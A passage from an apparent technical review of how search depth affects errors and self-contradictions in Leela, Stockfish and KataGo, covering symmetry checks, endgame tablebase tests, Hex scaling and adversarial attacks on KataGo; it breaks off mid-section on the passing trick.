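Large contradictions are rare but not negligible, since a rate of 0.2% means about 800 of the 400,000 positions. In one pawnless position, rotating the board raised White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%. Comparing the two estimates revealed the blunder without any outside judge.

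The rows of the table are hard to compare. Board transformation gives each position seven chances to fail. If the seven failed independently, the 19% rate at the lowest threshold would correspond to about 3% for each. The random positions are also very different from the games Leela learned from. Mirroring probably has a low failure rate because AlphaZero-style chess networks receive the board from the side of the player to move, which makes a position and its mirror image nearly the same input. Passing the mirror check would then reflect the input format more than Leela's judgement.

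### From one node to 3,200

Fluri and colleagues varied Leela's search budget only for the recommended-move check, on positions from human games.

| Size of gap | 1 node | 100 nodes | 200 nodes | 400 nodes | 800 nodes | 1,600 nodes | 3,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
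| Above 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Above 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.02% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Above 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The first hundred nodes remove most of the large gaps, cutting those above 0.25 from 11.2% to 0.5%. After that, the decline is steady but slower. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduces gaps above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of 3, and gaps above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%, a factor of nearly 7.

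Beyond the smallest budgets, the points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, at every threshold. Such a line is a power law. If $r(N)$ is the failure rate at $N$ nodes, then

$$r(N) = r(N_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln\big(r(N_0)/r(N)\big)}{\ln(N/N_0)}$$

As the budget grows by a factor of 32, from 100 to 3,200 nodes, the number of gaps above 0.05 falls by a factor of 4.8 ($\alpha \approx 0.46$) and the number above 0.25 by a factor of about 17 ($\alpha \approx 0.8$). Each doubling of the budget therefore removes about a quarter of the gaps above 0.05 and somewhat over 40% of those above 0.25.

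The engine needs $k^{1/\alpha}$ times as many nodes to cut the rate by a further factor of $k$. Making gaps above 0.25 another thirty times rarer, at one position in 100,000, would take about 70 times as many nodes, or roughly 200,000. The same reduction for gaps above 0.05 would take about five million. These figures are extrapolated from rounded percentages, and nobody has established that the power law holds that far. Even if it does, rounding means the estimate for gaps above 0.25 could be anywhere from about 145,000 to 325,000 nodes.

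Checking the extrapolation would take about 2,100 times as much computation, because collecting the same number of failures when they are thirty times rarer requires thirty times as many positions, and each position needs seventy times as much computation. An earlier round of the chess experiments, which stopped at 1,600 nodes, already took 73.5 days of processing on one graphics card.

The rates fall at least as steeply between 400 and 3,200 nodes as between 100 and 400. If self-play training leaves mainly the errors that search can't correct, the curve should instead flatten once the search budget exceeds the one used in training. The rates also show no sign of the floor that correlated leaf errors could produce. However, the recommended-move check is poorly suited to detecting either a flattening or a floor.

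### Why the recommended-move check favours search

Leela's evaluation of a position is the average value of the positions it searches below its best move. Most of the positions in that search come after this move. When Leela plays the move and searches again, it evaluates many of the same positions with the same network. If the network's values for these positions are all wrong in the same way, both evaluations contain the same error and the engine passes the test.

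Part of the gap doesn't come from the network at all. Before the move, the evaluation averages over every reply the search has tried, including bad ones. After the move, it is the value of the opponent's best reply alone. By the approximation in the discussion of convergence, an inferior reply with policy $p$ that is worse by $g$ gets about $c\,p\sqrt{n}/g$ of the $n$ visits after the recommended move. Its share of the visits times its disadvantage $g$ is $c\,p/\sqrt{n}$, so all inferior replies together shift the average by

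$$\frac{c\,S}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $S$ is their total policy. Suppose $c = 1.5$, the inferior replies have 80% of the policy, and 70% of the search goes to the recommended move. The shift is then about 0.07 at 400 nodes and 0.025 at 3,200. A network with perfect values would fail the check at the 0.05 threshold with the smaller budget and pass with the larger one. Some of the 19.5% are therefore probably by-products of exploration, and more search is bound to remove them. The forced-move check compares the same two quantities and has the same weakness.

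The two searches in a symmetry check have no positions in common. If the network makes different errors on a position and on its rotated copy, the searches can settle on different wrong evaluations. The recommended-move failure rate could therefore fall to zero without any change in the symmetry failure rate. Leela's node sweep measures how quickly its search becomes consistent with its own continuation, which is only a small part of evaluating positions correctly.

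### A genetic search for failures

Random sampling measures how common contradictions are, but it can miss the worst ones. Fluri and colleagues therefore ran a genetic search for pawnless positions that Leela, at 1,600 nodes, evaluates differently after the board is rotated by 180 degrees. The search starts from 1,000 random positions and favours those with the largest gaps between the two evaluations. It swaps pieces between pairs of these boards, then changes each board slightly, for instance by moving a piece to a neighbouring square. It restarts from new random positions after at most 20 generations and stops once it has examined 50,000 positions in total.

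In the first of three runs of the genetic search, 0.09% of the positions had gaps above 0.75, nine times the 0.01% from random sampling. The second run reached 0.2% and the third 0.08%. Random sampling found more gaps above 0.05, in 15.0% of positions against about 9% for the genetic search. Many of the positions with large gaps may be similar, because each generation descends from the last, so a ninefold increase doesn't necessarily mean nine times as many separate weaknesses.

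The comparison has another problem. The genetic search scores a single rotation, while the 400-node table takes the largest gap over seven transformations, and the paper doesn't state which method the random baseline used. Fluri and colleagues posted the paper in June 2023 and last revised it in October of that year, and the baseline changed between versions. At the same 1,600 nodes, an earlier version gives these rates for random sampling:

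| Random sampling, 1,600 nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Later version | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

The later rates are about four to five times as high at every threshold. The most likely explanation is that the earlier baseline tested one rotation and the later one tested all seven transformations, since taking the largest of seven gaps instead of a single gap can raise a failure rate up to sevenfold. If so, the earlier version gives the fair measure of the genetic search's advantage. There, the genetic search found gaps above 0.5 in 0.4% of positions, compared with 0.01% for the baseline, or up to forty times as many.

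The same reading would make the later baseline comparable with the 400-node table. Four times the nodes would then have reduced the rate of board-transformation gaps above 0.05 only from 19.1% to 15.0%, and of gaps above 0.25 from 0.6% to 0.4%. In the recommended-move check, the same increase reduced the corresponding rates from 19.5% to 10.5% and from 0.2% to 0.06%. Symmetry failures would therefore decline much more slowly with search than recommended-move failures, as the argument about shared positions predicts. This comparison rests on a guess about the baseline, and running the board-transformation check at several node budgets would give far better evidence. Running the genetic search at each budget would be more useful still, because it would measure how quickly the worst failures become harder to find.

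### Classical Stockfish with fifty times the search

The Stockfish experiments include all four checks at two budgets. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network, NNUE, and with the hand-written classical evaluation. They gave each version enough nodes to match Leela's strength at 400 nodes, about 81,000 for NNUE and 4.1 million for the classical version. To their surprise, the classical version contradicted itself less often. To find out whether its evaluation function was more consistent or its much larger search was correcting the evaluation, they reran the classical version at 81,000 nodes. The table shows the share of positions with gaps above 0.25.

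| Check | Classical, 81,000 nodes | Classical, about 4.1 million | NNUE, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 4.4% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Position mirroring | 4.5% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Forced move | 5.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Board transformation | 12.4% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

More search lowered the inconsistency rate in every row, most of all in board transformation, where it fell tenfold. The pawnless positions have only eight pieces, so a deep search can probably reach captures and checkmates that settle the result, and then the search no longer depends on the evaluation function.

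In the other checks, fifty times as much search cut failures by only about a factor of three. For mirroring, the exponent is about 0.3, so another tenfold reduction would take about two thousand times as much search. The improvement was smaller when small gaps were also counted, with mirror failures above 0.05 falling from 25.8% to 16.4%. Stockfish's exponents in these checks, which include the recommended-move check, are much lower than Leela's in the recommended-move check. The engines search differently and put their evaluations on different scales, so this doesn't show that Stockfish's method is worse at removing contradictions.

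The paper gives two figures for the larger budget, 4.1 million and 1.4 million nodes. The first appears more often and is probably right. If the second were correct, the larger budget would be seventeen times the smaller, and the exponent for mirroring would be about 0.4. Either way, two budgets are too few to show whether the decline is a power law. The sample sizes also differ, with 200,000 positions per check at the larger budget and 50,000 or 100,000 at the smaller.

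Fluri and colleagues take the comparison as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation function. Three of the checks support this. At 81,000 nodes, the version with the network would win a large majority of games against the classical version, yet it is no more consistent in the recommended-move and mirroring checks. In the forced-move check it has half as many failures, which is a smaller advantage than its playing strength would suggest. However, the evaluation function clearly matters in the board-transformation check, where the classical version fails more than three times as often with equal search.

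The experiment does not show whether Stockfish's mirror failures come from its search or its evaluation function. A search with a fixed node limit may examine moves in a different order after the colours change, and then stop at a different point. The resulting contradictions would be scattered noise, and could occur even if the evaluation function treated both colours identically. Comparing the evaluations of mirrored positions without any search would separate the two causes.

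Measuring playing strength can't replace testing for consistency. At equal strength, the classical version has less than a third as many mirror failures above 0.25 as the version with the network.

### Whether the budgets were too small

In an online discussion of the paper, a chess player objected that the experiments handicapped Leela by giving it too little search. A few hundred nodes take a fraction of a second, and the player doubted that Leela was superhuman even at 1,600. On a modest graphics card, a similar version of Leela took about 12,000 nodes, or a few seconds, to find the winning rook move in both positions of one published mirror failure. The player also suspected that artificial positions had inflated the failure rates in the node sweep.

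One of the paper's authors replied that the node sweep used only positions from master games. The author also cited a rough estimate that put a 2021 version of Leela at a human rating of about 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000, well above any human player. Contributors to the engine, the author added, thought recent versions were probably superhuman at as few as 20 nodes. After a private exchange, the objector partly retracted the criticism, accepting that Leela was almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes and up to 1,600, though probably not at one node.

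This settled the paper's claim that a superhuman engine can contradict itself. The objection about larger budgets is separate and still stands after the retraction. In serious use, an engine searches far more than 3,200 nodes, and the 200,000 nodes of the extrapolation would take about a minute on the objector's hardware. If nearly all the contradictions occurred at small budgets, users would rarely see one.

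One failure that disappears with more search doesn't show whether more search removes inconsistencies in general, because the measured trend already predicts this result. If mirror failures became rarer as quickly as recommended-move failures, going from 400 to 12,000 nodes would reduce the share of pairs with gaps above 0.25 from 0.2% to about 0.01%. Roughly 19 out of 20 published examples found at 400 nodes would then disappear. A more informative test would search a fresh sample of pairs at 12,000 nodes and count the failures that remain or newly appear.

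Leela's network has also changed since 2023. *Chessformer* describes an architecture that treats each square of the board as a separate input and adapts the network's attention to the geometry of chess. Integrating it into Leela added over 100 Elo points, enough to score about 64% against the older version. The new architecture may well have changed the failure rates too, but the Stockfish comparison suggests that a rating is not a reliable guide to them. Fluri and colleagues published their positions and scores, so researchers could run the same checks on a current network without new test material.

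### Meaningless stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of Go positions that are equivalent in practice but not by an exact symmetry. They took a position from a real game and added one or two stones that make no difference, such as a stone deep inside territory that already belongs to one side. Playing such a stone is in effect a pass, so the value of the position and the best move should stay the same.

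No rule of Go guarantees that an added stone is meaningless, so Lan and colleagues needed a referee to judge whether two positions were equivalent. They used KataGo's larger network with 800 visits (which they call simulations) per move. Two positions count as equivalent if the same player is to move and the referee's estimated win rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most 0.1. Each added stone must also change the win rate by no more than 0.1 compared with a pass. They helped the referee evaluate the altered position by making it consider the best move from the original one.

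They then looked for two kinds of failure. In a value failure, the engine's estimate is nearly right for the original position but wrong by at least 0.5 for the altered one. In a policy failure, the engine switches from a good move to one that lowers its win rate by at least 0.5. An error of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of 1.0 on Leela's scale, so this threshold is much higher than the 0.25 used in chess.

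Their program searched each game from end to beginning and counted the game as a success if it found one failure anywhere. There were about 600,000 altered positions per game on average, so the results are closer to those of the genetic search in chess than to a failure rate on random positions. Attacks with up to two stones found failures in more than 90% of games against the networks of four Go programs, including KataGo, without search. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four but didn't have the most robust value estimates.

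They tested the effect of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, with KataGo as the target.

| KataGo visits | Value, one stone | Value, up to two | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

A very small search gave no protection, and it made single-stone policy failures easier to find. But these failures fell from 15 games at 25 visits to 4 at 50. For policy attacks with up to two stones, the program had to query KataGo on about 12,500 positions per game at 25 visits and about 89,500 at 50. Even so, it found a losing move in 13 of the 19 games at 50 visits, a setting that Lan and colleagues regard as already superhuman. (Their abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but in the detailed results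 that is the figure for value failures.) The rates are uncertain because there were so few games. For example, 11 successes out of 19 are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 77%.

In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo finds the move with 50 visits. After two meaningless stones are added, it plays at E11 instead, which saves four of its own stones but lets the large group live. The policy now gives E1 so little probability that 50 visits aren't enough to discover its value. This is the neglected-move problem from the theory, and the formula implies that more visits would eventually correct it.

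The design of the experiment also makes search look effective. A failure counts only if the target's evaluation differs from that of the referee, which is KataGo with 800 visits and a hint. If the referee makes the same error even with that search and the hint, the program records nothing. As the target's visit count approaches the referee's, the success rate has to fall, whether or not the deepest errors are disappearing. Fluri and colleagues avoid this problem by using exact symmetries, which follow from the rules of chess and need no engine as referee.

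Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples and gave the results some independent support. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and agreed on the rest after longer thought. They could also confirm that all the wrong moves in the sample were mistakes when the target was a network without search, but only 70% of them when it used MCTS. Search had removed the most obvious blunders and left subtler ones, or in some cases perhaps moves that the referee had misjudged.

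Lan and colleagues also traced many policy failures to the network's overreliance on the last move. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and a pointless last move shifts its policy away from the important part of the board. They countered this by evaluating each position a second time with the recent moves in a different order and averaging the two policies. For the network without search, single-stone policy failures fell from 84% of games to 58%, and failures with up to two stones fell from 100% to 89%. Both rates are lower than those KataGo reached with 25 visits, and the correction requires one additional pass through the network.

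## Tests against known correct play

More search can remove a contradiction without removing the error behind it. Suppose a chess position is a draw because the weaker side has a fortress. With one node, the engine evaluates the position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.5. With 10,000 nodes, it evaluates both at 0.7. The two evaluations now agree, but their average error is the same.

Researchers can count an engine's errors directly in positions where they know the best play. In chess, endgame tablebases are databases that give the outcome and the best moves for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Exact solvers also exist for certain Go endgames and for Hex on small boards. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that after researchers solved awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, two top programs that people had assumed to be almost perfect turned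 out to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Leela in solved endgames

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine endgames with three or four pieces, using every position in which the choice of move can change the result. In the three-piece endgames, one side has a king and a queen, rook or pawn, and the other has only a king. In the four-piece endgames, each side has a king and one other piece. A move counts as correct if it preserves the result under best play, even if it wins slowly.

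The paper *On the Road to Perfection?* compares a strong network (self-play rating 3,062) with a weak one from an early stage of the same training (1,717). Haque's (2021) master's thesis of the same title adds full counts of the mistakes and a harder endgame, queen and rook against queen. The thesis covers a random 1% of that endgame, which gave 830,716 usable positions. The table shows the results as mistakes per million positions.

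| Endgames and network | Policy alone | 400 nodes | 800 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces, weak | 99,900 | 8,330 | 5,610 | 3,880 |
| Four pieces, strong | 2,310 | 35 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Five pieces, strong | 18,600 | 857 | 516 | 278 |

In the three-piece endgames, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none when searching 400 nodes. In the four-piece endgames, searching 400 nodes removed 98.5% of its mistakes, and searching 1,600 nodes left 89 mistakes among 20.6 million positions. The weak network searching 1,600 nodes made more mistakes than the strong network without search.

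Between 400 and 1,600 nodes, each doubling removed about 65% of the strong network's four-piece mistakes, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 1.5. The exponent was lower in the five-piece endgame, at about 0.8, and lower still for the weak network, at about 0.55. For contradictions, Leela's recommended-move check gave exponents between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. The positions and networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but wrong moves in these endgames don't disappear more slowly than contradictions.

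The strong network's four-piece mistakes fell by a factor of 2.9 from 400 to 800 nodes and by 2.8 from 800 to 1,600, so the improvement barely slowed beyond the 800 nodes per move used in Leela's training. More search also reduced the strong network's mistakes by a larger factor than the barely trained network's. Both results are evidence against the idea that self-play training leaves mainly the errors its own search can't correct. If it did, the improvement should slow beyond 800 nodes, and the strong network's mistakes should be harder to remove with search. Neither result settles the question. The strong network's better value estimates make every search more effective, and late endgames may be too rare in self-play for training to have removed many of their errors. The range from 400 to 1,600 nodes is also narrow for detecting a slowdown.

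By Haque's counts, more search never increased the total number of mistakes in any of the nine endgames. The paper's table of error rates probably has a misprint for king and pawn against king and rook. It shows the rate for won positions doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% once the engine searches 400 nodes, but 0.4% would mean thousands of mistakes and the count is 196. In queen against queen, mistakes in drawn positions did rise slightly, from about six at 400 nodes to nine at 800, then fell back to six at 1,600.

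Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by decision depth, which for a won position is the number of half-moves to checkmate under best play. For a drawn position, it is the longest such distance after any losing move. The policy alone made mistakes most often at depths that few positions have, even when checkmate was close, perhaps because its training data contained few similar positions. Search with 400 nodes corrected nearly all the mistakes at shallow depths, where it could reach the end of the game. Its remaining mistakes showed no relation to how common a depth was.

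Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, repeated part of the test with a later version of Leela, added Stockfish for comparison and covered 17 endgames. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Searching 400 nodes, which they tried on a few of the endgames, greatly reduced both engines' mistakes. The later Leela did not improve on the earlier one. It made mistakes in 0.96% of queen-against-queen positions, about six times the rate of Haque's strong network, probably because it ran with a weaker network or different settings.

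Sadmine and colleagues found a systematic error in how Stockfish plays the endgame in which White has a queen and a rook and Black has a single pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed without search, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. Human players rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn. The researchers did not include this endgame in their tests with search, so they did not directly measure how quickly search removes this type of mistake.

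### When search replaced the right move

In 19 of the four-piece positions, the strong network's policy chose the right move, but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes all chose a wrong one. The five-piece sample contains 27 more such positions. The 19 four-piece cases are very few compared with the roughly 47,000 four-piece mistakes that search corrected, but they make up more than a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 nodes.

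One test position is a pawn race. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and it is White's move. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. Leela's policy gives the pawn move 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, but its value output rates the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. After the pawn move, both pawns promote, and White wins Black's new queen with a third check, 15 half-moves into the line. The network evaluates the positions before that check as close to a draw, and the position after it at more than 0.99 for White. Until the search reaches the check, it therefore adds only near-draw evaluations below the winning move. The average value of the pawn move jumps at about 2,200 nodes, and Leela plays it from 2,700 nodes.

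Haque explains that in a long search, the average value comes to outweigh the policy in choosing a move. If the value output misjudges most of the positions below a move, searching them makes the choice worse than not searching. Here, search overruled only a slight policy preference for the right move. In another example, the policy gave the right move 7.3% and another move 7.0%. A 400-node search overruled that preference, and larger searches restored the right move.

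The list of 19 positions also happens to include mirrored pairs. Haque meant to keep only one position from each symmetric group, but some copies with the colours swapped remained. Of the 17 listed positions with a pawn on each side, 14 form seven such pairs. Leela plays a move that worsens the result in both positions of every pair, at all three search budgets. In two of the pairs, one position is also reflected from left to right, so the boards look different even from the side of the player to move. The list doesn't record whether Leela chose the corresponding wrong move in both positions of a pair. If it always did, a consistency check on its moves would have missed the mistakes in all seven pairs.

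The longest delay comes from the five-piece endgame. White has two winning moves, and the policy ranks one of them first. Leela plays it for the first 36 nodes, then switches to a move that only draws and later to another drawing move. It doesn't return to a winning move until it has searched 80,187 nodes, fifty times the largest budget in the main experiment. Haque describes this as a local case of lookahead pathology. Tests only at 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes would show no progress.

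Leela also needed a lot of search to correct its mistakes in some positions where policy and value were both wrong from the start. In one four-piece example, the network valued a drawing king move at 0.91 and the better of the two winning moves at 0.85, and Leela needed about 12,000 nodes to switch to a winning move. All the mistakes that Haque and colleagues followed in detail eventually disappeared, as expected from the convergence theorems.

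Plaskett's Puzzle is a famous composed endgame that stumped several grandmasters in 1987. In a corrected version, White can force checkmate in 29 half-moves, starting with a knight check. *Chess AI* reports that Leela did not find this win after searching 60 million nodes. Of those nodes, 92.4% went to another knight move and 0.36%, or about 216,000, went to the winning one.

The policy gave the first move of the solution a probability of 7.4%, high enough that the search didn't simply ignore it. Later moves in the solution sacrifice a bishop and promote pawns to knights instead of queens, and each unlikely move multiplies the search needed to see the point of the line. An output that predicts the remaining length of the game made the problem worse. Because every move appeared to lose, Leela concentrated on the one that would prolong the game. Stockfish found the solution at a nominal depth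 of about 40 half-moves. One puzzle composed to be as hard as possible can't be used to estimate an error rate, but it proves that a mistake can remain even with a search budget tens of thousands of times larger than those in the tablebase tests.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Chess positions get simpler as pieces leave the board, but a Go board fills up, so nobody can store all late Go positions in a database. Husna and Müller used endgames in which walls of safe stones divide the board into independent regions. Their solver works out each region separately, compares how much a move in each would gain, and searches the whole board only if the comparison leaves several candidates. It can handle endgames that last more than 60 moves.

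The tests include 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so one small mistake loses the game. The tests also include versions of the same problems with clearer walls, 126 positions from perfect games that the solver played out, and 371 positions from simplified versions of one large problem. A move counts as correct if it preserves the best possible result. The percentages below are averages over five runs.

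| Positions | Weak network, policy alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network, policy alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 simplified positions | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network's accuracy rose steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems, roughly what the strong network achieves with no search. The strong network's accuracy rose at first and then began to decline. They infer that in several endgames, correct moves at these budgets come more from chance than from understanding. The decline could also be partly due to chance, since each of the 22 problems is worth 4.5 percentage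 points and KataGo's choices vary from run to run. Even so, neither network's mistakes fell as steeply as Leela's did with only four times the search.

KataGo also played complete games against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. It preserved its win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game positions and in every game from the simplified ones. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), a talk on the Leela and KataGo projects, gives the score as 109 wins and 11 losses, but the budget as 100 nodes. The loss rate is much higher than the 1.7% of wrong moves in the table because a perfect opponent exploits every mistake. With a 1.7% risk of error at each move, a player would lose about 9% of won games within five or six moves.

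In problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. According to the talk by Haque and colleagues, KataGo's policy gave K1 a probability of 10%, behind three losing moves at 35%, 17% and 11%. KataGo never settled on K1 in searches of up to 200,000 visits, but switched between the three losing moves. It put White's chance of winning at 30–34%, although White can force a win. Since 10% is far more than a neglected move would get, the failure must come mainly from the evaluations further down the tree, which more visits of the same kind didn't improve.

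The modified version of problem C.11 shows that deeper search can hurt. After about 1,600 visits, KataGo settles on P9, one of four winning moves, but with longer search it switches to C5, which loses. It gives the losing moves high winning chances throughout, so it can barely distinguish them from the winning ones. In C.3, KataGo mistakes a won position for a probable loss, whereas in the modified C.11 it correctly judges that White is winning but is wrong about which moves keep the win.

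Husna and Müller found that KataGo makes mistakes in simple endgames with long corridors of similar value, and that it often captures a few stones when a quieter move is worth slightly more. They also checked how often it finds the move with the largest gain as the solver defines it, which is a stricter test than preserving the win. In 345 of the simplified positions where such a move exists, the strong network without search preserved the best result every time but found the strictly best move only 72.8% of the time. A search of 100 visits raised this to 73.8%. These errors don't change the result in those positions because several moves win, but in the original problems often only one move wins, so misjudging relative values in the same way loses the game.

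The contrast with Leela probably comes more from the positions than from the engines. In a four-piece chess endgame, a capture or promotion can settle the result within a few moves, and the search then replaces its estimates with near-certainties. In these Go endgames, the margin is half a point and depends on every region, so the search has to rely on estimates until almost the last stone. The solver succeeds because it adds up the regions instead of searching the whole board.

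### Average strength in Hex

The strongest evidence for smooth returns to search comes from Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. He measured their strength in Elo points and set perfect play at zero by playing his best networks against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

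For networks between random and perfect play, ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points. All these networks searched 64 nodes per move, both in training and in the rating games. Jones then took a selection of 9×9 snapshots and varied the search at play time from 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve. To hold the rating constant, a network with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the search, until it reached the minimum of one node. In symbols,

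$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-\log_{10} 15} \approx C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

A tenfold increase in search can replace about a sevenfold increase in training. A network with a hundredth of the training would therefore need about 225 times the search to perform equally well.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a general formula to one of Jones's curves, and the formula could predict ratings at larger search budgets from those at smaller ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that ratings also rise predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

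Equal Elo ratings don't show that an engine with more search makes the same mistakes as a better-trained one, because Elo reduces each player to one number. Jones calls a rating of −50 almost perfect. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with that rating has an expected score of 43% against a perfect player. In Hex the first player can always win, and in a match each side starts half the games, so two perfect players would each score 50%. A network that scores 43% therefore loses about one in seven of the games it should win. Those losses could all come from one weakness or from hundreds of unrelated mistakes. The rating also doesn't measure whether the network would give matching answers for a position and its rotated copy.

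The Elo system also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C by a predictable margin. Jones checked for this problem by rating all his snapshots again by their results against a single top network. The curves were noisier but had much the same shape. The trend is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of who played whom, but the check doesn't cover an opponent that specialises in one network's weakness.

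Jones notes that his results resemble a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computation wins two thirds of the time, about as often as in Hex. He says the resemblance may be a coincidence. If it isn't, it would explain why average strength rises so smoothly, but the toy game has no equivalent of a systematic error, because every draw has the same chance of being the highest. A network that consistently misjudges one kind of position is more like a player whose numbers can't exceed a certain limit, however many they draw.

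### Limits of solved positions

Researchers can solve some positions because they are small, late in the game or unusually orderly, and search is also more effective when a position is small or late. In the consistency tests on classical Stockfish, extra search likewise helped far more on boards with eight pieces than on positions from master games. The error rates measured for Leela are therefore probably lower than its error rates in the middlegame. The Go problems have the opposite bias, because Berlekamp and Wolfe composed them to be difficult.

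An average over every possible position can also hide a weakness in one type of endgame. Of Leela's 89 mistakes at 1,600 nodes, 52 came from the endgame with one pawn on each side, and none came from rook against rook. The tablebases include many positions that no sensible game would reach, so the rates don't show how often a player would see such a mistake in a game. Leela can avoid these mistakes by looking up the answers in a tablebase during play.

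A fairly small experiment would give a better picture of the errors that persist longest as search deepens. If the power law for the four-piece endgames continued, only about one of the 89 mistakes would remain at 32,000 nodes. Searching each of those positions to a million nodes and recording when Leela settles on a correct move would take at most 89 million nodes, about one and a half times as many as *Chess AI* used on a single puzzle. The experiment could also include a fresh sample of positions that Leela plays correctly at 1,600 nodes, to count how many it gets wrong with a deeper search. Repeating all this with a current network would also help, since Haque's strong network dates from 2021.

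None of these positions were chosen to expose the weaknesses of Leela or KataGo. The tablebase tests used every position or a random sample, the Go problems and Plaskett's Puzzle were hard for people before these engines existed, and in Hex the networks mostly played one another. In the Go endgames, walls of safe stones also settle most of the board in advance, so KataGo never has to evaluate whether a large group will live.

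## Trained adversaries against KataGo with large search budgets

Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo by leading it to build a large group of stones in a ring. KataGo keeps evaluating the group as safe until it is almost lost, and losing a group that large often decides the game. They mainly targeted the strongest KataGo network at the time, which its developers had not yet trained on positions from this attack. The program still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

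### Training against a frozen victim

In self-play, both sides improve together. Wang and colleagues instead froze the victim, KataGo, and trained only the adversary, using positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. The adversary had a small network and started from random weights.

Like KataGo, the adversary chooses moves with MCTS, but its search also has to predict the victim's replies. Wang and colleagues mainly used two models of the victim to do this. The policy-only model draws each reply directly from the victim's policy. This takes little compute and is accurate for a victim that doesn't search, but it becomes less accurate as the victim's search budget grows. The full-search model runs the victim's whole search again at every point in the tree where the victim is to move. This is as accurate as a prediction can be, but it multiplies the compute needed by the victim's budget.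 An adversary with 600 visits would need about six billion victim visits to choose one move against a victim with ten million.

An adversary that starts with random play would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so it first trains against early, weak versions of the network. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version. After it beats the strongest network playing without search, KataGo's search budget increases in steps, mostly by doubling, to 131,072 visits.

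Training the best adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train its victim. The adversary still played Go very poorly. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary, so the adversary must win by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not through general skill.

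### The passing trick

The first weakness found in training involved the end of the game. A game of Go is over when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments remove hopeless stones only from territory that is provably safe. Elsewhere, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

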